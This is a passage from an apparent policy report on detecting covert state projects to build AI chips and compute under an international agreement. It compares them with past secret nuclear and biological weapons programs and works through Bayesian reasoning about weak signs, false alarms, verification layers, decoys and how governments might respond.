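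These percentages are forecasters' judgments. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Smuggling gives a rough comparison. Subtracting the documented cases from Epoch AI's median estimate leaves about 360,000 H100e that nobody had publicly identified, or 1.6 percent of the world's stock at the time. The smugglers took two years rather than one, but they were competing businesses, not a single state effort. The top of the AI Futures range therefore seems attainable unless enforcement became much better than it was in 2024 and 2025.

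The estimate also depends on the United States looking for diversion a year before the deal exists. During that year there would be no treaty inspectors, and a state could move its own legally bought chips into storage without breaking any rule.

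## How long past secret weapons programs stayed hidden

States have hidden weapons programs from spies and inspectors, and those cases give a rough idea of how long a rebuild might stay secret. Most well-documented cases are nuclear. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Most recent programs have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, tubes that spin very fast to separate a rare form of the metal from the common one. Centrifuges can also make fuel for power plants.

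In the table, foreign governments "knew" once they had identified both the activity and its purpose. By then some had been suspicious for years.

| Program | Work began | Foreign governments knew | Public knew | What gave it away | How near completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | 2001 | About the end of 2001 | August 2002 | Satellite images, purchasing records | Over five years from operating |
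| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | 2006, perhaps earlier | By 2009; years earlier, according to US officials | September 2009 | Intelligence work; Iran's own letter | About two years from its planned opening |
| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | Photographs from inside | Months from operating |
| Yongbyon, North Korea (centrifuge hall) | 2009 | November 2010 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to a visitor | Finished, according to North Korea |
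| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina (enrichment) | 1978 | 1981 or 1983 | November 1983 | Argentina announced it | Three to five years from first output |
| Iraq (enrichment by several methods) | Early 1980s | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | A lost war, a defector, inspections | Perhaps one to three years from a bomb |
| Soviet Union (biological weapons) | About 1973 | 1989 | 1992 | A defector | Running for years |

If work at Fordow began in 2006, the median delay between the start of work and other countries learning of it is three to five years, the figure for Argentina. But seven famous cases aren't a fair sample. Including programs that nobody ever found would lengthen the typical delay, and including those that governments quietly stopped early would shorten it.

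### Two Iranian enrichment plants

On August 14, 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington about secret sites at Natanz and Arak. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the group said front companies were buying nuclear material and equipment.

*NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, disputes the credit often given to the Iranian opposition group NCRI for discovering the site. It cites a trade journal's report that US analysts had grown increasingly suspicious of Natanz over the year before December 2002, based on satellite images and purchasing information. In mid-2002 the United States gave the coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Lewis thinks somebody then leaked the information to NCRI, which mistook Natanz for a plant that made nuclear fuel. Nobody publicly identified it as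 a centrifuge plant until December 2002, as Lewis points out in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007).

Natanz was unusually easy to spot because Iran dug two enormous pits for it. Foreign governments also had the longest warning in the table, since IAEA (2009) dates the start of operations to February 2007, but Iran still finished the plant. CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* describes a similar problem in North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan, where US policymakers concluded that they had no strong way to block programs that were fully under way.

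Iran put its next enrichment plant, Fordow, in a mountain tunnel on a military site near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran told the IAEA about it. A US official said Iran came forward because it knew US intelligence had found the site. Common Dreams (2009) disputes this, arguing that US intelligence didn't know Iran's reasons.

Even after inspectors had visited Fordow, its start date remained in dispute. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that Iran said construction began in the second half of 2007, while the IAEA had satellite images of construction in 2002 and 2004, and of steady work since 2006. Brannan, in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, put the start between January 2006 and June 2007 and thought the earlier tunnel entrances probably had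 nothing to do with enrichment yet. Fordow stayed secret from the public for two to seven years, depending on which work counts as the start. The same doubt would arise with a chip plant or data center that began as an ordinary project and later changed its purpose.

Fordow's size was a clue to its purpose. World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration* reports that inspectors found a plant for up to 3,000 centrifuges, with no nuclear material in it yet. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reports that 3,000 centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for about one bomb a year, while Natanz had room for more than 50,000 centrifuges. A plant as small as Fordow would have added little to the fuel supply of a civilian power program.

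### Six years to identify a Syrian reactor

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (Federation of American Scientists, 2008) is a transcript of intelligence officials explaining how they found the reactor.

From 2001 US intelligence agencies had information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. By 2003 they thought the dealings were probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the project was or where. In 2005 they learned that it was in the Dayr az Zawr region, and a search of satellite images turned up a large building that was already complete on the outside. It had no power lines, large vents or visible cooling system. They learned what it was in spring 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground,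 some showing a reactor vessel under construction. The windows, doors and holes in the walls matched the building in the satellite images. Israel bombed the reactor that September, when it was weeks or months from operating.

Syria hid the features of its reactor that an analyst would look for first. Thin outer walls and a false roof disguised the building's outline, which would otherwise have resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. An underground tank would hold cooling water from the river, and a separate pipe would return the hot water. A data center beside a river could use the same arrangement. The Yongbyon reactor produces about 25 MW of heat, roughly as much as 12,000 H100e would produce with the same heat output per H100e as Huawei's Horinger campus.

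At the time of the strike, the officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that its plutonium was for weapons. They still believed the plutonium was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it, but they had found no plant for extracting it and no work on a bomb. With a rebuild, analysts could likewise be certain that a building was an advanced chip plant but have only an argument, and no physical evidence, that its chips would lack locks.

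The US government kept its findings from the public for seven months after the strike because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. A government that discovered a rebuild could also have reasons to stay quiet, so a lack of public warnings would be weak evidence that nobody had noticed.

### Plants that outsiders missed

In November 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site. Decision Sciences, which sells detection equipment, describes the plant as hidden until then. Analysts had monitored Yongbyon by satellite for years, but North Korea had put the centrifuges in an existing building. Hecker's hosts said they had started work in April 2009. If so, the hall took 19 months, close to the 21 months in the earlier example of a switched fab, and outsiders got no warning.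 US officials had suspected since 2002 that North Korea was enriching uranium somewhere. The speed of the work suggests that North Korea had practised at another site first.

Argentina kept its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu secret by telling very few people. It began the plant in 1978, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the entire project, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence assessments. None of the assessments written before Argentina announced the plant mentioned it, although a 1985 CIA document claimed that the agency had known since 1981. The study suggests that US intelligence may have seen the site without understanding it, since a former Argentine official said that the US embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to visit because of satellite images. The Argentines camouflaged everything, and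 the attaché learned nothing from the visit.

Iraq hid its program while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at a research center where Iraqi scientists were working on weapons in other buildings. Iraq's main enrichment method used giant electromagnets, a 1940s technique that most experts considered obsolete. The magnets needed a lot of electricity, which Iraq supplied to one plant through buried cables from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away. The United States had two nuclear sites on its target list when it began bombing in January 1991, but inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

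Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says this near miss led to much stronger inspection rules. Inspections under the older rules focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but other governments discovered the secret programs, or their owners abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest rules now in wide use, but there have been only a few known attempts at serious cheating under them.

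The Soviet biological weapons program was the largest of these programs and stayed hidden the longest. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, the Soviet Union expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug industry. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly raised suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that plausible for years. Britain learned the program's true scale in 1989, when the head of a Biopreparat institute defected. The program employed tens of thousands of people, so the simple leak model used earlier would predict exposure almost at once. It stayed secret for about 16 years, which is a good reason not to rely on that model for a closed society.

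Some sites have stayed secret longer than the programs they served. Iran ended most of its organised work on a bomb, the Amad Plan, in 2003. Israel seized Iran's nuclear archive in early 2018. Albright and Burkhard (2021), in *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure*, list 20 main sites and find that outsiders had not known that nine of them existed. Two of the nine, both tunnel complexes, were visible in commercial satellite images, but outsiders hadn't recognised them as part of a weapons program.

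### The aluminum tubes

The best-known mistake in the other direction came in October 2002, when US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could have a bomb before the end of the decade. Much of the case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought Iraq would use them as the spinning rotors in centrifuges. It cited the strength of the alloy, the very precise dimensions Iraq demanded, the price and the secrecy of the purchases.

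Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good rotors, but they matched the body of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq had been making for years from the same alloy. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. After the invasion, US investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and wanted the tubes for rockets.

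Iraq did buy the tubes in secret, but a country under sanctions also has to hide its purchases of rocket parts. The CIA showed that someone could, with effort, make centrifuges from the tubes, but it did much less to show that centrifuges were a better explanation than rockets. Iraq could also have wanted the precise dimensions, for instance, to make its rockets fly straighter. An analyst who found a sanctioned chip company buying etching tools through a front company could easily make the same mistake.

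Analysts' failure to find Iraq's program before 1991 probably made their later assessments worse, because it inclined them to assume that Iraq was hiding more. UN inspectors were also out of the country from late 1998 until November 2002. An inspection settled a similar suspicion about North Korea. In 1998 US officials suspected that tunnels at Kumchang-ri hid a nuclear plant, but a US team visited the next year and found them empty. NTI revisits this case in its work on open-source evidence.

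### Missile silos in the desert

In the summer of 2021, researchers looking through commercial satellite images found fields of missile silos under construction in western China. The first, near Yumen in Gansu province, had about 120 silos and had been under construction for roughly a year. A second, near Hami in Xinjiang, had about 110 and had been under construction for only a few months. China had put up shelters to hide the holes, but more than a hundred identical shelters in a regular grid were easy to recognise once someone had seen the pattern.

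Support sites took longer to understand. In May 2026, Reuters reported more than 80 launch pads in the desert around two octagon-shaped bases, 140 and 230 kilometres from the Hami silos. China had built the bases over the previous six years, and analysts had already described them, but nobody had reported how far the network of pads extended. Five security scholars agreed that the network could support China's nuclear forces. They couldn't tell which weapons would use the pads, or whether the bases would store missiles or fit warheads.

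Images also don't show how many silos hold missiles. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had probably loaded about 100 of the more than 300 silos in its three main fields. Images of a new data hall likewise don't show how much computing hardware is inside, though the heat it gives off provides some indication.

Buckley and Chang describe a harder case in Sichuan, where China has been upgrading nuclear sites that date from the 1960s. At one of them, Pingtong, a building with a 360-foot ventilation stack resembles plants elsewhere that make the plutonium cores of warheads. The physicist Hui Zhang told them that outsiders can see the plant expand but don't know how many warheads it has produced. Some of the upgrades may only be for safety. Analysts have much the same trouble estimating a chip plant's output from its floor space.

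### How often intelligence services have been right

Studies of intelligence on nuclear programs disagree about whether errors are usually overestimates or underestimates. Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, compared declassified Cold War assessments and found that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, though he treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

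*Misunderestimation* (2006), an unpublished conference paper, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly.

Part of the answer may be that American analysts' accuracy changed over time. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied almost 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960, mainly because analysts stopped predicting bombs in countries that never built them. A 1974 estimate scored 89 percent. The choice of countries also matters, since Miller's sample includes easy cases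 such as Denmark, while *Misunderestimation* covers only states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons.

Some assessments scored well even though analysts had missed the hidden plants. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* rates several assessments of Argentina's intentions as accurate, although the analysts didn't know that the enrichment plant existed. Analysts also failed to predict timing. In 1969 British intelligence promised six months' warning of a full Indian nuclear test, but not of a simple demonstration. In 1972 US analysts put the odds of a test in the next several years at about even. Neither service gave any warning before India exploded a device in May 1974.

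Bollfrass found that analysts assessed large, complex programs less accurately, and a rebuild would be both large and complex. They also did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, although a foreign supply chain ought to make a program easier to follow. Western intelligence watched Pakistan's chief nuclear buyer, A. Q. Khan, early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Strict inspections improved the assessments, even when inspectors checked only declared sites. That supports keeping inspectors at known chip plants even if a state would do its secret work elsewhere.

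### How well the comparison fits AI chips

Rising Powers Initiative summarises research on centrifuge development in twenty countries, which concludes that secret plants are enormously difficult to detect. An AI rebuild would need far more power than a centrifuge plant. If a simple centrifuge draws about 100 watts, Fordow's 3,000 would need only 0.3 MW. The 500,000 H100e program described earlier would need about 3,500 times as much for its chips. Even if the state split it among a hundred sites, each would draw more than 30 times as much as Fordow's centrifuges. The long delays in detecting nuclear programs may therefore overstate how long a state could hide a program that needs power lines and cooling equipment on a gigawatt scale.

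Chips, however, leave no radioactive traces. According to the nuclear scientist Scott Kemp in MIT News' *Explained*, reactors give off heat and leak small amounts of xenon and krypton, while a leaking enrichment plant produces a dust found nowhere else. But *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* notes that nobody has deployed a robust system for detecting such emissions, partly because simple countermeasures can defeat detection. None of the discoveries in the table began with a radioactive trace, so the lack of one would probably make the initial search only slightly harder for outsiders.

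Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm a suspicion of secret chipmaking than one of secret uranium enrichment. An inspector can wipe a wall and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped. No comparable test would show that a fab made chips without locks last year, unless someone had kept the chips, the masks or accurate records.

The comparison with nuclear programs is also weaker because data centers have ordinary civilian uses. Few countries enrich uranium, so finding an undeclared centrifuge hall is strong evidence of a secret weapons program. China alone has more than 1,000 data centers, so finding another would not prove that a secret AI program exists. The Soviet biological program may be a closer match than the nuclear ones because it could be hidden within a real industry and much of its equipment had peaceful uses.

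A rebuild might also finish sooner. In the earlier example, the switched fab completes the program in 21 months and the new fab with imported tools takes 57. If outsiders needed three years to recognise the rebuild, which is the middle delay using the CIA's account of Argentina, they would do so 15 months after the switched fab finished but 21 months before the new one did. If they needed five years, they would be too late for both. Kemp points out that a state with enough nuclear material can assemble a bomb in an office building, so outsiders have to detect the program while the state is still making the material. A trained model would be similarly easy to hide.

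## Weighing the signs together and deciding when to raise an alarm

Analysts rarely get evidence as clear as the photographs from inside Syria's reactor. In the case of a secret rebuild, they would more often have several weak signs, each with a possible innocent explanation. They can use Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability, to calculate how strongly these signs together point to a rebuild.

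### Combining weak signs

The calculation starts with a prior, which is the probability an analyst gives to a rebuild before looking at the signs. Each sign has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the sign is if a rebuild is under way than if it is not. The analyst converts the prior to odds and multiplies:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3$$

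Suppose the prior is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The country then imports unusually many etching tools (ratio 2), recruits lithography specialists at very high pay (3) and buys memory that its declared products don't explain (4). The ratios multiply to 24, so the odds become 24 to 19, a probability of about 56 percent.

Multiplying the three ratios is correct only if nothing except a rebuild links the signs, and an ordinary drive for chip self-sufficiency could cause all three. Suppose the signs appear in 40, 30 and 40 percent of countries with a rebuild, and in 20, 10 and 10 percent of countries without one. If the signs were independent within each group, all three would occur together in 4.8 percent of countries with a rebuild and 0.2 percent of the others, which gives the ratio of 24. But if self-sufficiency drives make all three occur together in 0.8 percent of countries without a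 rebuild, the ratio falls to 6, and the probability of a rebuild is about 24 percent.

| Prior | Combined ratio of 6 | Combined ratio of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 5% | 24% | 56% |
| 20% | 60% | 86% |

The absence of an expected sign is evidence against a rebuild. Suppose 80 percent of rebuilds need new high-voltage lines, and 20 percent of countries without a rebuild build such lines anyway. Finding new lines multiplies the odds of a rebuild by 4. A thorough search that finds none divides the odds by 4, which would lower an initial probability of 5 percent to 1.3 percent. An analyst who records only suspicious discoveries will overestimate the chance of a rebuild.

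### Where real numbers could come from

These numbers are illustrative. To estimate a real ratio, an analyst needs to know how often a sign appears when a state is secretly rebuilding and how often it appears when no rebuild is under way.

How often a sign appears without a rebuild is easier to estimate, because ordinary countries, companies and buildings are plentiful and can be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten give figures that could be used to estimate this for cooling towers. A data center with 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and it would probably need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If nine in ten hidden data centers with 10,000 H100e had one, the ratio for a small building would be 0.9/0.03 = 30. Among larger buildings, 43 percent have one, so the ratio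 would be about 2. Even a ratio of 30 is only evidence that the building is a data center, and doesn't show who controls the chips.

Estimates of how often a sign appears with a rebuild have to come from past secret programs, but the known ones are few and aren't a fair sample. Exercises in which one team hides something and another looks for it could help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a competition in which teams run small AI clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated. The organisers could find out who had cheated and measure how often cheating was detected. But this would mostly test what teams can hide inside known clusters, which is a different problem from finding a secret site.

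The prior is even harder to estimate. About 25 states, roughly one in eight, are thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, but far fewer could build AI chips, and their motives would differ. An analyst can reasonably raise the prior when a state's incentives change, even before any sign appears. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, the Center for a New American Security judged in late 2023 that chip smuggling to China was still fairly small but expected larger operations, and it seems to have been right.

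### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose analysts have a list of 100 suspicious sites, of which two really belong to a rebuild. They use a test that catches 80 percent of real sites and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent ones. On average it flags 1.6 real sites and 9.8 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is real is

$$\frac{1.6}{1.6 + 9.8} \approx 14\%$$

The test gives the right answer for about 90 of the 100 sites, yet six out of seven alarms are false.

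Follow-up checks help a lot if they are independent of the original test. The figures in the table hold only if each further check is as accurate as the original and analysts apply it only to sites still under suspicion.

| Checks | Real sites still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is real | Real sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% | 20% |
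| Two | 1.28 | 0.98 | 57% | 36% |
| Three | 1.02 | 0.10 | 91% | 49% |

By the third check nearly every alarm is real, but the analysts have dismissed almost half of the real sites. A better approach would be to keep watching sites that a check doesn't flag and to use inspections, which are more accurate, as early as possible. An inspection that caught 95 percent of the real sites and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the innocent ones would raise the probability that a flagged site is real from 14 percent to 94 percent.

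A second check adds little if it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. If analysts flag a bitcoin mine because of its cooling towers, a thermal image will show that the towers are hot and seem to confirm the suspicion. If the second check still caught 80 percent of real sites but also wrongly flagged 60 percent of the innocent ones, the chance that a flagged site was real would rise only from 14 to 18 percent.

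Analysts looking for smaller hidden sites have to rule out many more innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They add that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw power steadily, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. If a test wrongly flagged 10 percent of 30,000 sites, analysts would have 3,000 false alarms to check.

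### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, sets out the most detailed scheme for combining verification methods under an agreement. The scheme has six layers, each of which should be able to verify the whole agreement if it works as intended. The layers have to cover both declared computing and undeclared clusters.

| Layer | What it does at declared sites | How it addresses undeclared clusters | Use against a rebuild |
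|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Locked chips refuse forbidden work | None, because the new chips have no locks |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Verifiers track chips from the fab onward, or lock the servers | Only if verifiers know the fab and its true output |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether power use matches the declared work | Same as for network taps | Same as for network taps |
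| Whistleblower programs | Staff report false declarations | Staff report hidden sites | Good, if insiders can reach someone |
| Interviews | Contradictions expose false declarations | Contradictions point to hidden sites | Limited to people the state makes available |
| National intelligence | Agencies check declarations independently | Agencies search for hidden sites | Good, and needs no consent |

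The three technical layers therefore contribute little against a rebuild unless verifiers already have access to the fab. The paper acknowledges a similar limit, saying that locked chips offer assurance only after verifiers have found the chip plants and perhaps the older clusters.

A state that cheats can choose where to do it, so a system's chance of catching a violation, the paper argues, is roughly the chance at its weakest point. If verifiers had a 95 percent chance of catching misuse of declared chips but a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, a state would hide a cluster, and the 95 percent figure would be almost irrelevant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogs 28 verification mechanisms, also treats covert projects as a separate category.

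Satellite images, open sources and supplier records only supplement the scheme's stronger layers, because a state can get around them. The paper argues that evading them can still expose a program to those stronger layers. For instance, a state that put a data center under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building such centers, and that company's staff could talk.

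The three layers that rely mainly on people can fail together, much as individual insiders can all stay silent. If each layer had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a rebuild, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66 percent. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the state's security is tight enough to defeat all three, and otherwise each has an independent 60 percent chance. Each layer's overall chance is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 47 percent.

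### Would outsiders find a running project?

Published opinions differ widely, partly because people have different projects in mind. A co-author of *AI 2040* wrote in an online discussion that outsiders would very likely detect a covert project with 500,000 H100e, but was less sure without better technology. In the *AI 2040* scenario, improved lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without revealing their secrets make governments very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. Neither tool is available today in the form the scenario needs. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the same group, says more work could significantly improve its analysis of covert projects, so "very likely" is best treated as an informed guess.

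A commenter on the scenario put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70 percent. The commenter assumed a stricter world, in which governments had dismantled advanced chip production and blown up their own EUV machines, and a project that might have 100,000 hidden chips. In that world, a secret program would have less legal chipmaking to hide among. The commenter also thought that AI chips mostly fail after about five years, so the project would have to keep finding new ones, and that outsiders would notice if it used its AI to build large numbers of robots or drones.

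The same commenter doubted that the United States or China would try, because both would fear AI and expect to be bombed if caught. Another participant replied that each country could still gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed. Their disagreement is about the prior probability of a secret project and doesn't affect how easily outsiders would find one that did exist.

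Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence. Small sites lack the features that reveal large ones, aircraft need access to the state's airspace, and power monitoring needs the cooperation of its utilities. They caution that their figure for the smallest site that satellites can reliably find comes from one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

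*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under water only in demanding conditions, and that ordinary industrial buildings would be easier to use because equipment and staff could arrive without attracting attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state with similar reactors might run such a cluster without using the public grid.

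These views are more compatible than they look. A single site with 500,000 H100e would need about 650 MW using Nvidia H100s, or about a gigawatt using the Huawei chips at Horinger. Either site would be hard to miss. The same computing power spread over a hundred buildings would be close to the limit of what satellites can find. Human sources could still reveal that the project existed, even if nobody could locate most of its buildings.

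The estimates also lack a deadline. Suppose the commenter's 70 percent applies to a period of ten years, with the same chance of discovery each month. The chance of discovery within the first 21 months, the length of the fast rebuild described earlier, would then be

$$1 - 0.3^{\,1.75/10} \approx 19\%$$

Even if espionage would probably uncover a secret project eventually, relying on it for a timely warning could still be a mistake.

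### Choosing a response

A government doesn't have to choose between silence and a public accusation. It can ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, publish its evidence or restrict supplies. Let *F* be the cost of a step if there is no rebuild, and *B* its net benefit if there is one. The step is better than doing nothing when the probability of a rebuild is above

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F + B}$$

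The costs and benefits below are invented, but they show why different steps need different amounts of evidence.

| Step | Cost if there is no rebuild | Benefit if there is one | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in private | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Demand an inspection | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Publish the evidence | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Restrict supplies | 400 | 100 | 80% |

With these values, the 24 percent from the earlier example would justify an inspection, and the 56 percent would justify publication. An analyst who wrongly treated the three signs as independent could therefore cause a public accusation when the evidence justified only an inspection.

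Besides damaging the agreement and the accuser's credibility, a false accusation could persuade an innocent state to start the rebuild it was accused of.

But waiting has a drawback even if the evidence keeps improving, because a response achieves less as the rebuild nears completion. Restricting supplies is most useful before the fab has its tools. If the benefit in the last row fell by half, the probability needed would rise from 80 to 89 percent, so an agency that waited for stronger evidence could reach 85 percent and still be short of the threshold. The fast example gave only ten months of warning, so it makes sense to settle in advance what evidence would trigger each step and how long the state has to answer.

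*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a similar series of escalating steps for ambiguous findings. Verifiers would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They could then investigate the suspicious organisation or site more intensively, for instance by interviewing more staff. Further steps are using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, temporarily shutting down some or all of the state's AI clusters, and imposing partial penalties.

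Requests for clarification and focused investigations are good responses to a suspected rebuild. A shutdown is less useful, because verifiers can only confirm that the clusters they know about are off. Partial penalties address the risk that a state could commit many small violations and keep each one ambiguous, but they are hard to justify while the state may be innocent. A government could limit itself to steps it can reverse, such as delaying an export licence.

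Even a private question can warn the state that someone is looking, and a guilty state could then move equipment, coach its staff or alter its records. Before asking, an agency should therefore collect any evidence the state could destroy, such as images of deliveries or samples of chips on sale. The agreement can make refusing to answer a violation in itself, so that no one has to prove what the state was hiding.

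### Deliberate deception

The calculations so far assume that innocent sites look suspicious by accident. A state could also create false signs to waste investigators' time. Suppose it adds 20 decoys to the earlier list of 100 sites, and the test flags them as often as it flags real secret sites. The test then produces 16 more false alarms, and the chance that a flagged site is real drops from 14 to 6 percent.

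A decoy data center needs a substation and cooling units but no AI chips, so it would cost far less than a working one. Electric heaters could make it look like a working data center on a thermal camera. Inspectors would quickly recognize a decoy once inside, but the state could use each harmless discovery to argue that the next inspection request was harassment.

Analysts can guard against deception by giving less weight to signs that are easy to fake. A purchase order, for example, is much easier to fake than a gigawatt of heat, which would take a gigawatt of electricity to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some verification methods so that experts can test them and keeping others secret, which would make it harder for a state to prepare for all of them.

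AI may make deception easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available but will also create a flood of disinformation and noise, so human sources will become more important. That seems right for a rebuild, since an insider can explain a building's purpose when images and documents don't reveal it. But a state can send a false defector, so analysts would still want physical evidence that supports an insider's account.

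### Who is watching now

IFP recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies develop ways to find out, without a foreign country's cooperation, where competitors there keep large quantities of AI compute and how they use it. It suggested using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and accounting for AI chips along the supply chain. It compared this monitoring to the way US agencies track nuclear material to support IAEA investigations.

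IFP argues that checks at declared data centers are worth little unless each side is confident that the other has no large unreported ones. It adds that governments or companies might want an agreement before the technical checks are ready, and intelligence agencies would then have to judge whether the other side was complying. Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by what IFP calls optimistic measures.

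*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to check each other, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. That interest could also tempt them to exaggerate what they find.

Some monitoring already happens, though intelligence agencies don't reveal how much they can see. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Has Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts* relays a Reuters report that US authorities hide location trackers in shipments of AI chips they consider at high risk of diversion to China. The Commerce Department's export enforcement agency is typically involved, and the FBI may be too. Outside government, Epoch AI maps data centers and estimates smuggling, C4ADS searches trade and procurement records, and SemiAnalysis sells data on AI data centers.

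Most of these efforts began as ways to answer commercial questions or enforce export controls, and they are best at tracking chips designed by American companies. A tracker in a shipment of Nvidia chips would not help find chips that a state had made itself. Data center surveys could still find the buildings that held those chips, but only a few groups do that work publicly.
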